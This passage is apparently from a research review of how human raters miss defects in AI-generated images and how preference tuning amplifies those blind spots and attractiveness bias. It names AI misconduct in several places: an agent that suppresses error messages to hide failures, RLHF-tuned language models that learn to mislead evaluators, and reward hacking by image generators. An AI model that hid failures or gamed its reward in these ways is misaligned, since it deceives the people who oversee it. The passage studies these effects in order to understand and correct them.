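Several experiments have measured lower detection rates for some kinds of scene, but most cannot show whether viewers looked less carefully or had less to find. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft quiz in which 12,500 players judged images in August 2024. Players correctly judged 65% of the images of people and 59% of the landscapes, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to people's skill with faces, but the landscapes may also have contained fewer errors.

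The same doubt applies to newer images. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, asked people to mark defects in 600 images from Midjourney, Imagen and Flux. About half of the images showed people or hands, and the rest showed objects or scenes. The researchers kept the answers of 23 participants. Most of these participants saw no defect in 136 of the object and scene images, but only 18 of the images of people or hands.

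One experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) replaced part of a photograph with generated content, which also left faint traces in the rest of the picture. A second version restored the original pixels outside the edited part, and sensitivity among 153 viewers fell from 0.92 to 0.73, so the seemingly invisible traces had helped people.

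When the edit lay outside the most eye-catching area, the traces left by editing changed accuracy by 15.5 percentage points for pictures of faces. For indoor scenes without faces, the change was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. People may therefore notice faint irregularities better around a face than in a room, unless the editing left stronger traces in the face pictures.

Generated news scenes also seem to pass as photographs more easily than everyday scenes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, showed everyday scenes to one group of participants and subjects such as war, disasters and religion to another. At first, participants recognised 65% of the unaltered generated images of everyday scenes as generated, but 46% of the others. Accuracy on photographs was similar (82% and 84%). After seeing a few examples, they recognised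 66% and 59% of the generated images. The everyday set included images from much older generators, which could explain the initial gap. But the second group's improvement suggests that part of the difficulty was not a fixed limit of perception.

Text in an image can make people more suspicious without helping them tell real images from generated ones. Tan's participants called 51.3% of real receipts and lists synthetic, the highest rate among ten categories. They missed only 29.1% of the generated ones, but their d′ was about 0.5, the lowest of the ten. For damaged electronics, they missed 43.1% of generated images, yet their d′ was slightly higher, about 0.7. This ranking is uncertain because each category had little more than a hundred judgments each for real and generated images.

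Raters plausibly overlook errors in crowds and background people, but this is less well supported. It is consistent with the slow detection of background changes and the low accuracy on candid groups. But Kamali and colleagues did not test it directly by comparing the same defect on a main subject and on a passer-by.

The claim that people overlook errors in unfamiliar places and scripts is also an informed guess. Like the untrained students in Diel and Lewis's greeble experiment, a viewer who does not know Ukrainian uniforms has no reason to object to a wrong one, and someone who cannot read Tamil may find a garbled shop sign as convincing as a correct one. Kamali's participants came from 165 countries, but the researchers did not collect the demographic data needed to test whether people spot errors better in scenes from their own culture.

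## What can a model learn from differences its raters do not see?

How much a blind spot affects the finished generator depends on how weakly raters perceive the defect, how strongly the developer tunes it, and what else raters like about the defective image. A short calculation connects these quantities.

### From sensitivity to votes

Suppose a rater compares two portraits that are identical except that one has a malformed ear. Each portrait gives the rater an impression of how sound it is. The impression varies from one look to the next, and signal detection theory usually treats this variation as a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the sound portrait's impression is higher by d′, and the rater picks whichever portrait makes the better impression at that moment. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the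 variances of the two impressions add up. The rater therefore picks the sound portrait with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the inverse of the function $z$. This is the formula from the mask experiments, solved for the proportion of right answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the log-odds of that probability:

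$$\Delta = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With a d′ of 1, raters choose the portrait without the defect 76% of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.15. With a d′ of 0.3, they choose it 58% of the time, and the gap is 0.34. At low sensitivities, the gap is about 1.13 times d′, so halving the raters' sensitivity roughly halves the penalty for the defect.

### From votes to images

Most preference tuning tries to raise the score without moving too far from the original generator. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of this compromise. Their subject is language models, but the formula applies to any generator:

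$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{old}}(x)\; e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ before and after tuning, $r(x)$ is its score, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ sets how heavily tuning penalises departures from the original generator, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger tuning. Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal result, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

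Dividing the formula for defective portraits by the formula for sound ones removes $Z$ and leaves the odds of a defect:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose half of the generator's portraits have a malformed ear, so the original odds of a malformed ear are 1, and the developer tunes with a $\beta$ of 0.25. In the last two columns of the table, the portraits with malformed ears also have warmer light, which adds 0.5 to the score because raters like it. With no other difference, the portrait with warmer light would get 62% of votes.

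| Sensitivity to the defect (d′) | Votes for the sound image | Defects after tuning | Votes for the sound image, if the other has warmer light | Defects after tuning, in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 1% | 66% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 20% | 46% | 66% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 38% | 88% |

When nothing competes with the defect, raters' low sensitivity only slows its removal. When d′ is 0.3, the developer has to tune about 3.4 times as strongly, with a $\beta$ of about 0.07, to reduce malformed ears to 1%. At zero sensitivity, no amount of tuning helps, because the votes contain no information about the ear.

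Warmer light changes the result much more when sensitivity is low. Raters with a d′ of 0.3 still count the defective ear against the portrait when they notice it, but the light counts for more, so tuning makes the defect more common than it was at the start. This happens when d′ is below about 0.44. Attractiveness is a real feature that can compete with defects in this way.

When raters do not see a defect, tuning an image generator on their ratings can lead to neglect or substitution. In neglect, the defect stays about as common as before. In substitution, it becomes more common because the images that contain it also have something else that raters prefer. A malformed ear in a finished portrait could result from either, so researchers have to compare the tuned generator with its untuned version to tell them apart.

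Substitution requires the defect and the liked feature to occur together. If the generator produces warm light just as often with sound ears as with malformed ones, tuning can favour the light without favouring the defect. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the original generator's outputs. They also show that the size of the change depends on how mixed those outputs were.

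This second result matters for defects that the generator often produced before tuning. If 99% of its portraits had malformed ears, the same tuning that reduced defects from 50% to 1% would leave malformed ears in about half of the portraits, even though raters see them just as well. A defect's survival after tuning therefore does not by itself show that raters have a blind spot for it.

Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues gave 78% right answers for own-race faces and 73% for other-race faces. If these were preference votes, the same tuning would reduce the share of distorted faces from half to 0.6% for own-race faces and 1.8% for other-race faces. The second figure is three times the first, but both are low. With a competing feature worth 0.5, they would be about 4.5% and 12%. A modest blind spot may thus have little effect until something else leads raters to favor the distorted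 faces.

### Strong tuning favours the faults that raters miss

Some malformed ears are glaring and some are subtle, but the worked example treats them all as equally visible. Suppose nine in ten defective portraits have a subtle fault and slightly better light than the sound portraits, and win 55% of votes against them. The other tenth have a glaring fault and win only 5%. Overall, the votes split evenly between sound and defective portraits.

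Shapira and colleagues show that under weak tuning, the direction of change depends on the average score gap. This is an average of log-odds, so a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. In this example the average gap is −0.11, so weak tuning makes defective portraits slightly rarer.

Strong tuning has the opposite effect. If all the sound portraits have the same score, a $\beta$ of 0.25 raises the share of defective portraits from 50% to 67%, and almost none of the defective ones have the glaring fault. The exponential in the formula gives the most weight to the highest-scoring images, and the highest-scoring defective portraits are those whose faults raters overlook. A developer who checked the results by eye would see the bad ears disappear even though defective portraits had become more common.

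### Pairs, single ratings and large crowds

Viewers are sometimes biased towards answering "real" for a whole group of faces, as Lawrence's students were for White men. Whether this bias affects training depends on how the developer asks the question.

If a rater compares two portraits of White men, the leaning towards "real" applies to both and cancels out, as in the paired mask tests. It does not cancel out in single ratings. A rater with a d′ of 1 and no leaning calls 69% of sound portraits and 31% of defective ones real, a difference of 38 percentage points. A rater with the same d′ who leans towards "real" by one standard deviation calls 93% and 69% real, a difference of 24 points. A reward model trained to predict these percentages learns a smaller penalty for the defect from the second rater, although both raters perceive it equally well.

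Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) report in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* that most perception laboratories favour forced-choice tests because they reduce the effect of response bias, even though yes-or-no tests need fewer trials. They also cite critics who doubt that forced choices are entirely free of such bias. A rater may, for instance, favour the picture on the left. A bias cancels only if it applies to both images. If the prompt asks for a doctor and the two pictures show people of different ethnic groups, the reward model may learn the rater's bias as a preference for one group.

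Weak perception is easier to overcome than a bias in single ratings, because the errors of independent raters tend to cancel. If each of 101 raters has a 58% chance of picking the portrait without the flaw, the majority picks it about 96% of the time. A reward model trained on the individual votes still learns a reward gap of 0.34 between the two portraits, and the extra votes only make that estimate more precise. If the developer trains it on majority verdicts instead, it learns a much larger gap.

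Majority verdicts also magnify competing preferences. When warmer light reduces the sound portrait's share to 46%, a majority of 101 raters picks it only about 21% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

Adding more raters doesn't help if none of them can see the defect, but a few who can are enough to provide some signal. Suppose one rater in ten has a d′ of 2 and the rest have a d′ of zero. Together they choose the portrait without the defect 54% of the time, and tuning with a $\beta$ of 0.25 reduces the share of portraits with the defect from 50% to 34%.

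### Can a penalty carry over to another group of faces?

A reward model might judge faces that its raters perceive poorly more accurately than the raters do. It computes internal features of an image and learns how much weight to give each one. If the same feature responds to malformed ears on all faces, a penalty learned from faces the raters perceive well also applies to faces they perceive poorly.

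Suppose raters have a d′ of 1 for defects in group A's faces and 0.3 for defects in group B's, and four-fifths of the pairs show group A. A reward model that can learn only one penalty for both groups fits the pooled votes, 72% of which favour the image without the defect. This gives a reward gap of 0.97 between the two images. With the same tuning as before, defects fall to 2% in both groups. That is much lower than the 20% group B would have had if the model had fitted only the votes on its faces, and slightly higher than the 1% group A would have had.

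This benefit is not guaranteed. A large network can learn from the votes that malformed ears matter less on group B's faces, and more data makes that easier. The network may also represent ears less accurately on faces that were rare in its own training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models respond to race as well as to quality. Researchers could test this directly by adding identical defects to faces from different groups and comparing the drop in score with the raters' sensitivity for each group.

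A more basic obstacle is that a reward model may fail to learn a penalty its raters could have taught it. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of generated images in which people had judged one image to be free of artefacts and the other to contain them. The reward model HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, close to the 101 expected by chance. Another reward model, ImageReward, scored the clean image higher in 133 pairs and gave both images the same score in seven.

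Treated as forced choices, these results give HPS a d′ of about 0.12 for these artefacts and ImageReward about 0.65, on the same scale used for human perception. The people who labelled the pairs could see the faults, so a blind spot in human vision cannot explain why HPS missed them. HPS's raters may have cared more about other things, or the network may have been too coarse to pick up the difference. The test did not compare groups of faces.

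### When the generator pursues the score too far

The formula for tuned odds assumes that training stops at a precise balance between the score and the original generator, which real methods only approximate. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) compared the formula with common versions of reward guidance, in cases simple enough to solve exactly. Reward guidance uses the score to steer each image as it forms, without changing the generator's parameters.

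In one example, images follow a normal distribution and the score falls with the squared distance from a best point. At a moderate strength of guidance, the ideal formula moves the average image two-thirds of the way to that point and keeps a third of the original variance. The simplest practical method moves the average 8% past the point and keeps only 14% of the variance. It overshoots because it estimates the future score from a single guess at the finished image, and adding more guesses reduces the error only slowly.

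Dandapanthula and Boffi also considered two widely separated kinds of image, equally common at first, one of which scores higher. If the score is constant within each kind, guidance has no slope to follow, and the two kinds remain equally common however large the difference in score. Well-formed and malformed ears could behave like this if the generator has no gradual path from one to the other.

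Generating several images and keeping the highest-scoring one works better here. With $n$ images, the chance of ending up with the better kind is $1 - 2^{-n}$, or 94% for four images. Even a faint penalty would be enough if nothing else affected the score, but in real images, differences in light or composition could easily outweigh it.

Reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, is when further training raises the score but makes the images worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Researchers have seen it in image generators for several years. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that methods based on reward gradients often produced over-detailed images with fine-grained noise. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes detecting the problem by scoring the images with reward models not used in training.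 If a generator is over-optimised, those scores fall, or rise only slowly, while the training score climbs.

Hong and colleagues trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with several rewards. The HPS reward produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Rewards for matching the prompt produced simple scenes centred on one object. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared under every reward they tried, including a combination of two.

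They then added a reward for images without artefacts, using a vision-language model whose instructions they had optimised on about 200 labelled images. The model scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Combining this reward with HPS raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetics score from 0.61 to 0.55. This drop would be expected if removing artefacts conflicted with the appeal that HPS had encouraged.

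A reward model can be over-optimised even when it is trained on millions of votes. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about five million votes from Arena, covering more than 100 generators. When they tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on the reward model's score alone, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. They describe preference rewards as "largely blind" to properties that votes rarely reflect, such as whether every requested object is present.

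Their remedy combines the preference score with checklists for each prompt and a set of detectors for known exploits. One detector flags garbled text that nobody requested, and another flags images that are too photographic when the prompt asks for a cartoon. When a detector flags an image, any positive preference reward for that image is cancelled. Avoiding exploits adds no reward, so the generator cannot raise its score that way alone. Tuning with the full system raised FLUX.2-dev's Arena rating by 69 points, which means voters would prefer the tuned version in about 60% of direct comparisons.

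Detectors of this kind work only for problems that somebody has already noticed. Garbled text and oversaturated colour are errors of the reward model, which people can see as soon as they look at the new images, whereas a blind spot is an error of the raters. Raters judging the tuned generator's images would notice the garbled text but could miss the malformed ear a second time, and an Arena rating would not show whether they had.

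### Raters who see only part of the outcome

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of what happens when raters see only part of what they judge. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater reads only the log. If the rater is too ready to believe that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, training rewards the agent for hiding failures.

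The theory distinguishes the true value of an outcome, $G$, from the value the rater expects after seeing part of it, $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater's votes depend only on $G_{\text{obs}}$, so that is what the system learns to increase. The overestimation error for an outcome $s$ is

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big)$$

and the underestimation error, $E^{-}$, is the same with the two values exchanged.

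Lang and colleagues compare a system that raters wrongly judge best with one that really is best. They prove that the first must either make raters overestimate it more than they do the other (deceptive inflation), or sacrifice real value to keep raters from underestimating it (overjustification), or both. Neither requires any intention to mislead. The proof assumes that the same outcome always looks the same to the rater. They argue that the result also holds for direct preference optimisation.

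A portrait generator would show deceptive inflation if it learned to put malformed hands in shadow, where raters assume they are normal. It would show overjustification if it spread out all five fingers in every portrait, even when this made the pose less natural.

Image raters are shown the whole picture but fail to take all of it in, whereas the reader of a log has part of the record hidden from them. What image raters notice also varies from one look to the next, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *RLHS* (2025) argues that similar problems arise whenever raters are very uncertain, whether because they cannot perceive the present state clearly or because they cannot predict what will follow.

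A second theorem from Lang and colleagues shows why shared blindness is hard to fix with votes alone. Even if the developer has unlimited comparisons and knows exactly what raters believe after seeing part of an outcome, the votes may be compatible with several different sets of values. If raters cannot tell malformed ears from normal ones, they vote the same way whether they would be appalled by the malformed ears or indifferent to them. To find out which, the developer has to point out the ears and ask.

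Knowing what raters can see may still help. In a small simulation, Lang and colleagues tested four situations in which standard training led to the wrong behaviour. Training that accounted for the simulated rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), suggests training the reward model only on what the rater saw. If it has access to the full outcome, it can learn from the votes that faults the rater could not see do not matter. For images, this might mean training it on copies as small as those on the rater's phone, although this would not reproduce the limits of the rater's attention.

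### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The best-known experiment on this danger used language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language-model counterpart of the reinforcement learning described for images. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right and ten minutes to judge each program.

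| Reward used in tuning | Wrong outputs accepted before tuning | Wrong outputs accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Tuning hardly made the outputs more often correct, but people approved of them more. Participants spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less.

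The programming task closely parallels substitution. Participants in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest available tests as the reward. After tuning, the model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, but its faulty programs could still pass all the tests participants wrote. Its programs also became harder to read.

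Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's question-answering experiment. The reward models never received the passage the questions were about, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The model being tuned received such short extracts that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. Some of the programming problems were also cut short.

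Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the study that used general chatbot preferences, with a newer model and the full passages. This time, tuning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, still using the newer model, most of that gain disappeared, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return, so missing information was not its only cause. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was an intended part of the design. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or retest the other two versions.

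The criticism weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary tuning of language models, but the comparison is still informative about image raters. Without the passage, a reward model barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, like a rater who cannot see a malformed ear, so training rewarded little except persuasiveness. With the passage, the same kind of training made the answers more accurate. This fits the worked example, in which tuning removes defects if the votes reflect them and otherwise favours other qualities.

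*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar side effects in a language model tuned on human feedback. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the tuned model's responses the top rating. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements after tuning.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction about direction more directly. They gave language models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and used public reward models to score responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As they generated more responses to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common for the questions where it had scored higher and less common for the others. Raters can see agreement and may like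 it, so this experiment supports the part of the calculation about competing preferences, but it does not test what happens when raters cannot perceive an error.

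## Do raters mistake attractiveness for image quality?

In a portrait, the person's looks may be the feature most likely to offset a defect in raters' votes. People tend to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities, such as competence or happiness. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect. Mannering and colleagues tested whether an attractive face also makes the image itself seem better.

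### A ranking test with hidden photographs

The researchers recruited 51 people through the online platform Prolific and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set came from a diffusion model and two were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but participants believed that all four were AI-generated. Some participants ranked the faces for "image fidelity/quality" and others for aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

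The main analysis compared only the two photographs in each set. Neither contained generator errors, so a rater judging fidelity alone had little reason to favour one. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, for both fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006), but the tendency was weaker for fidelity (p = 0.028 for the difference). They also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

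Participants had to rank the faces, so attractiveness may have served only to break ties between equally good photographs. They also rated attractiveness after ranking, and having just placed a face first may have made it seem more attractive. The result therefore shows that attractiveness and ranking are correlated when fidelity is about equal, but not that attractiveness outweighs a visible defect.

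### Attractive fakes against plain photographs

In a second analysis, which included the generated faces, Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with two competitors. One used the less attractive photograph in each set, and the other used the more attractive generated face. They replayed the participants' choices 10,000 times in random order, then did the same with the more attractive photographs and the less attractive generated faces.

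| | Less attractive photographs against more attractive generated faces | More attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attractiveness of photographs | 34.1 | 63.5 |
| Mean attractiveness of generated faces | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| Elo lead, all participants | 124 points for generated faces | 12 points for photographs |
| Elo lead, judging fidelity | 117 points for generated faces | 3 points for generated faces |
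| Elo lead, judging aesthetics | 131 points for generated faces | 24 points for photographs |

By the Elo formula, a lead of 124 points means winning about two in three comparisons, while a lead of 12 points means winning barely more than half. The second comparison does not exactly reverse the first, because its attractiveness gap was only 9.8 points, compared with 33.8. Participants rated the generated faces more attractive overall, averaging about 61 compared with 49 for the photographs.

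A straight line through the two results puts generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when attractiveness is equal. Two results are too few to establish that lead, but they give no sign that participants favored photographs for being real. Software for detecting generated images rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets. Participants may not have noticed the difference between generated and real faces, or may not have cared about it.

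Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as a constructed scenario that reveals a vulnerability. It does not measure how far attractiveness has distorted any existing leaderboard. They chose the competing faces using the participants' attractiveness ratings, which makes the gaps in attractiveness larger than in a typical pair of images.

### The same preference in reward models

To test whether reward models share this preference, Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and produced 16,000 edited images, using an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, such as "attractive", "young" or "pointy nose". They calculated the correlation between edit strength and the reward models' scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

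| Scoring model | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP (control) | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

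The first five are reward models trained on human preference choices. Several of them start from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. CLIP's pattern differs from theirs, which suggests that they acquired the preference for attractive faces during that training.

LAION-Aesthetics, which predicts how appealing an image is, is a weaker control. It also learned from how much people said they liked images, though they gave ratings on a ten-point scale instead of choosing between pairs. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces its training data to votes on a photography competition website and ratings by AI enthusiasts. Its correlation with "attractive" could also be almost as high as 0.31, the size of the fifth-strongest correlation, so the control does not rule out a bias as large as ImageReward's.

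When the reward models received a specific caption for each image, written by a language model, the correlation between their scores and attractiveness usually shrank, and for ImageReward it disappeared. The instructions to ImageReward's raters emphasized fidelity, which may explain its weaker bias, but the reward models differ in many other ways.

The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3, the only one of the five models that learned partly from real images, on unedited photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of photographs with beauty ratings, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. The researchers also ran a regression that drops the least useful attributes first as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained until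 the penalty reached 0.63, while "wearing hat", the second-to-last attribute to drop out, was removed at 0.25.

### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues next used reward gradients from these scores to tune two image generators. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a faces-only generator with PickScore. They then trained a classifier to rate the attractiveness of the faces from 0 to 1. Average predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of tuning for both generators, and the faces also became younger and more often female.

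They then tested whether the score could override a prompt. They asked three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo, which had followed the prompt less closely at the start. Raising the score made these images match the prompt less well, even though HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward matching it.

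In a smaller test with PixArt-α, attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. A user who wants an ordinary-looking person may therefore be unable to get one by changing the prompt.

The measurements depend on a classifier that agreed only 81% of the time with CelebA's attractiveness labels, which are human judgments of celebrities. That error rate could not plausibly produce a rise from 0.15 to 0.87, but it makes smaller changes harder to interpret. Tuning also removed some artefacts, which may have made the classifier more likely to label the faces attractive. The experiment did not include a generator tuned to remove artefacts without preference scores, so it cannot separate the effect of removing artefacts from any other effect of the preference scores.

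### Generated faces are attractive without being asked

Other generators also produce attractive faces by default. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 51,300 faces from 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026 with 89,435 photographs. A typical prompt asked for a person of a given ethnic group or nationality, sex and occupation, such as a Korean female lawyer, and did not mention looks. On three automated measures of attractiveness, the generated faces scored on average 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations higher than the photographs.

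The researchers also asked 550 adults in the United States to rate 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7. Participants saw only the face, without hair, clothes or background. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

Automated measures and human ratings gave different results for recent generators. By the automated measures, the advantage over photographs shrank with each version of Midjourney and was gone for Google's Nano Banana Pro. In human ratings, Midjourney's advantage was 0.97 points for version 6 and 1.62 for version 8, and Nano Banana Pro's was 0.37. Alvero and colleagues suggest that measures trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer generated faces appealing. A developer who relied on such a measure could conclude that the problem was gone when it still showed up in human ratings.

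The choice of training images could also be a cause, alongside preference tuning. Developers used LAION-Aesthetics to select training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, according to Taylor and colleagues, so people's tastes influenced those generators before anyone compared their outputs. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, already scored well above photographs on all three automated measures. Alvero and colleagues could not separate the effects of tuning from those of training data, filtering and design.

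#### Differences between racial groups

The advantage varied by group. One of the three automated measures ranked White faces as most attractive and another ranked Korean faces first, but all three placed Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. On both main measures, White faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces for every generator.

The measures might be biased towards White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs. In photographs, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 points on one main measure and 0.38 on the other. In generated faces it was 0.61 and 0.74, so the generators seem to have widened it. Differences in estimated age, skin lightness and about 40 other features explained only 23% of the gap on the first measure and 1% on the second.

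This check removes any fixed advantage that a measure gives to White faces, but the measure could still respond more strongly to the same beautification on a White face. Human raters found generated faces more attractive than photographs in all six broad groups tested, so the bias towards attractive faces is not limited to White ones.

Generators also reproduce the halo effect. Doh and Gulati (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, analysed 26,400 faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion and found a systematic link between attractive faces and positive attributes.

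Seeing attractive generated faces can make people judge real ones more harshly. In a hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 people assessed fictional job applications with photographs. Those who had also seen applications with generated faces, chosen for their attractiveness, recommended the candidates with real faces for interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% among people who had seen only ordinary photographs. Raters who see many generated portraits might similarly become harsher towards ordinary faces, but the experiment did not measure judgments of image quality.

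### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its output:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

Here $S$ is the original score, $A$ is the attractiveness that the classifier predicts, and $\hat{S}$ is the corrected score. A negative $\beta_0$ takes points away from attractive faces, while $\beta_1$ shifts all scores equally and so never changes which image wins. The two numbers are chosen to minimise

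$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second contains the mutual information $I(A;\hat{S})$, which measures how much can be inferred about a face's corrected score from its attractiveness and is zero when the two are independent. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

For each of five generators, the researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 faces and tested it on 9,000 others. Across four reward models and the five generators, the correlation between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, it fell from 0.33 to 0.09. That drop requires subtracting about a quarter of a standard deviation from the score for each standard deviation of attractiveness.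 The corrected scores would still correlate at about 0.97 with the originals, so most rankings would barely change.

The method requires few resources, and the fitted numbers carry over to new faces from the same generator. But the test uses the same classifier that supplies the values to subtract. Subtracting a quantity from a score nearly always weakens the correlation between them, so the drop does not show that people would find the corrected scores less biased. This is a practical concern because human and automated ratings disagreed in the study by Alvero and colleagues.

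The correction could also weaken the penalty for some defects. If a malformed mouth lowers a face's predicted attractiveness, the formula restores part of the score the face lost for the malformation. Mannering and colleagues did not test whether the corrected scores identify defects better, nor did they tune a generator with them. They consider changing the raters' instructions a more durable remedy because it can reduce the bias before it enters the data.

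### A wider taste for polished pictures

Reward models can also favour conventional beauty in images without faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 image captions to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur, poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators produced one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. The researchers then checked which image reward models scored higher when given the rewritten caption. A vision-language model, whose judgments agreed closely with people's, decided which image matched that caption better.

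HPSv3 scored the better match higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. HPSv2.1 did so 57% of the time and PickScore 85%. CLIP and a similar network, BLIP, neither of which was trained on preference choices, reached 91% and 97%, so the captions were not too difficult for networks of this kind. PickScore did fairly well here even though its scores correlate strongly with facial attractiveness, which suggests that favouring attractive faces and favouring polished images are partly separate biases.

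Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with facial expressions. They edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then had reward models score the versions. When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. A version of the FLUX generator tuned partly on HPSv2.1 also produced less convincing anger, but more convincing happiness, than the version it started from.

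The test most relevant to fidelity used 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each one, a generator made a clean image of the same subject. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect in the photograph. A generator tuned on these scores may learn to avoid effects that real cameras record. The photographs were unusual, so the result may not apply to ordinary snapshots.

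### Liking a face is different from believing it

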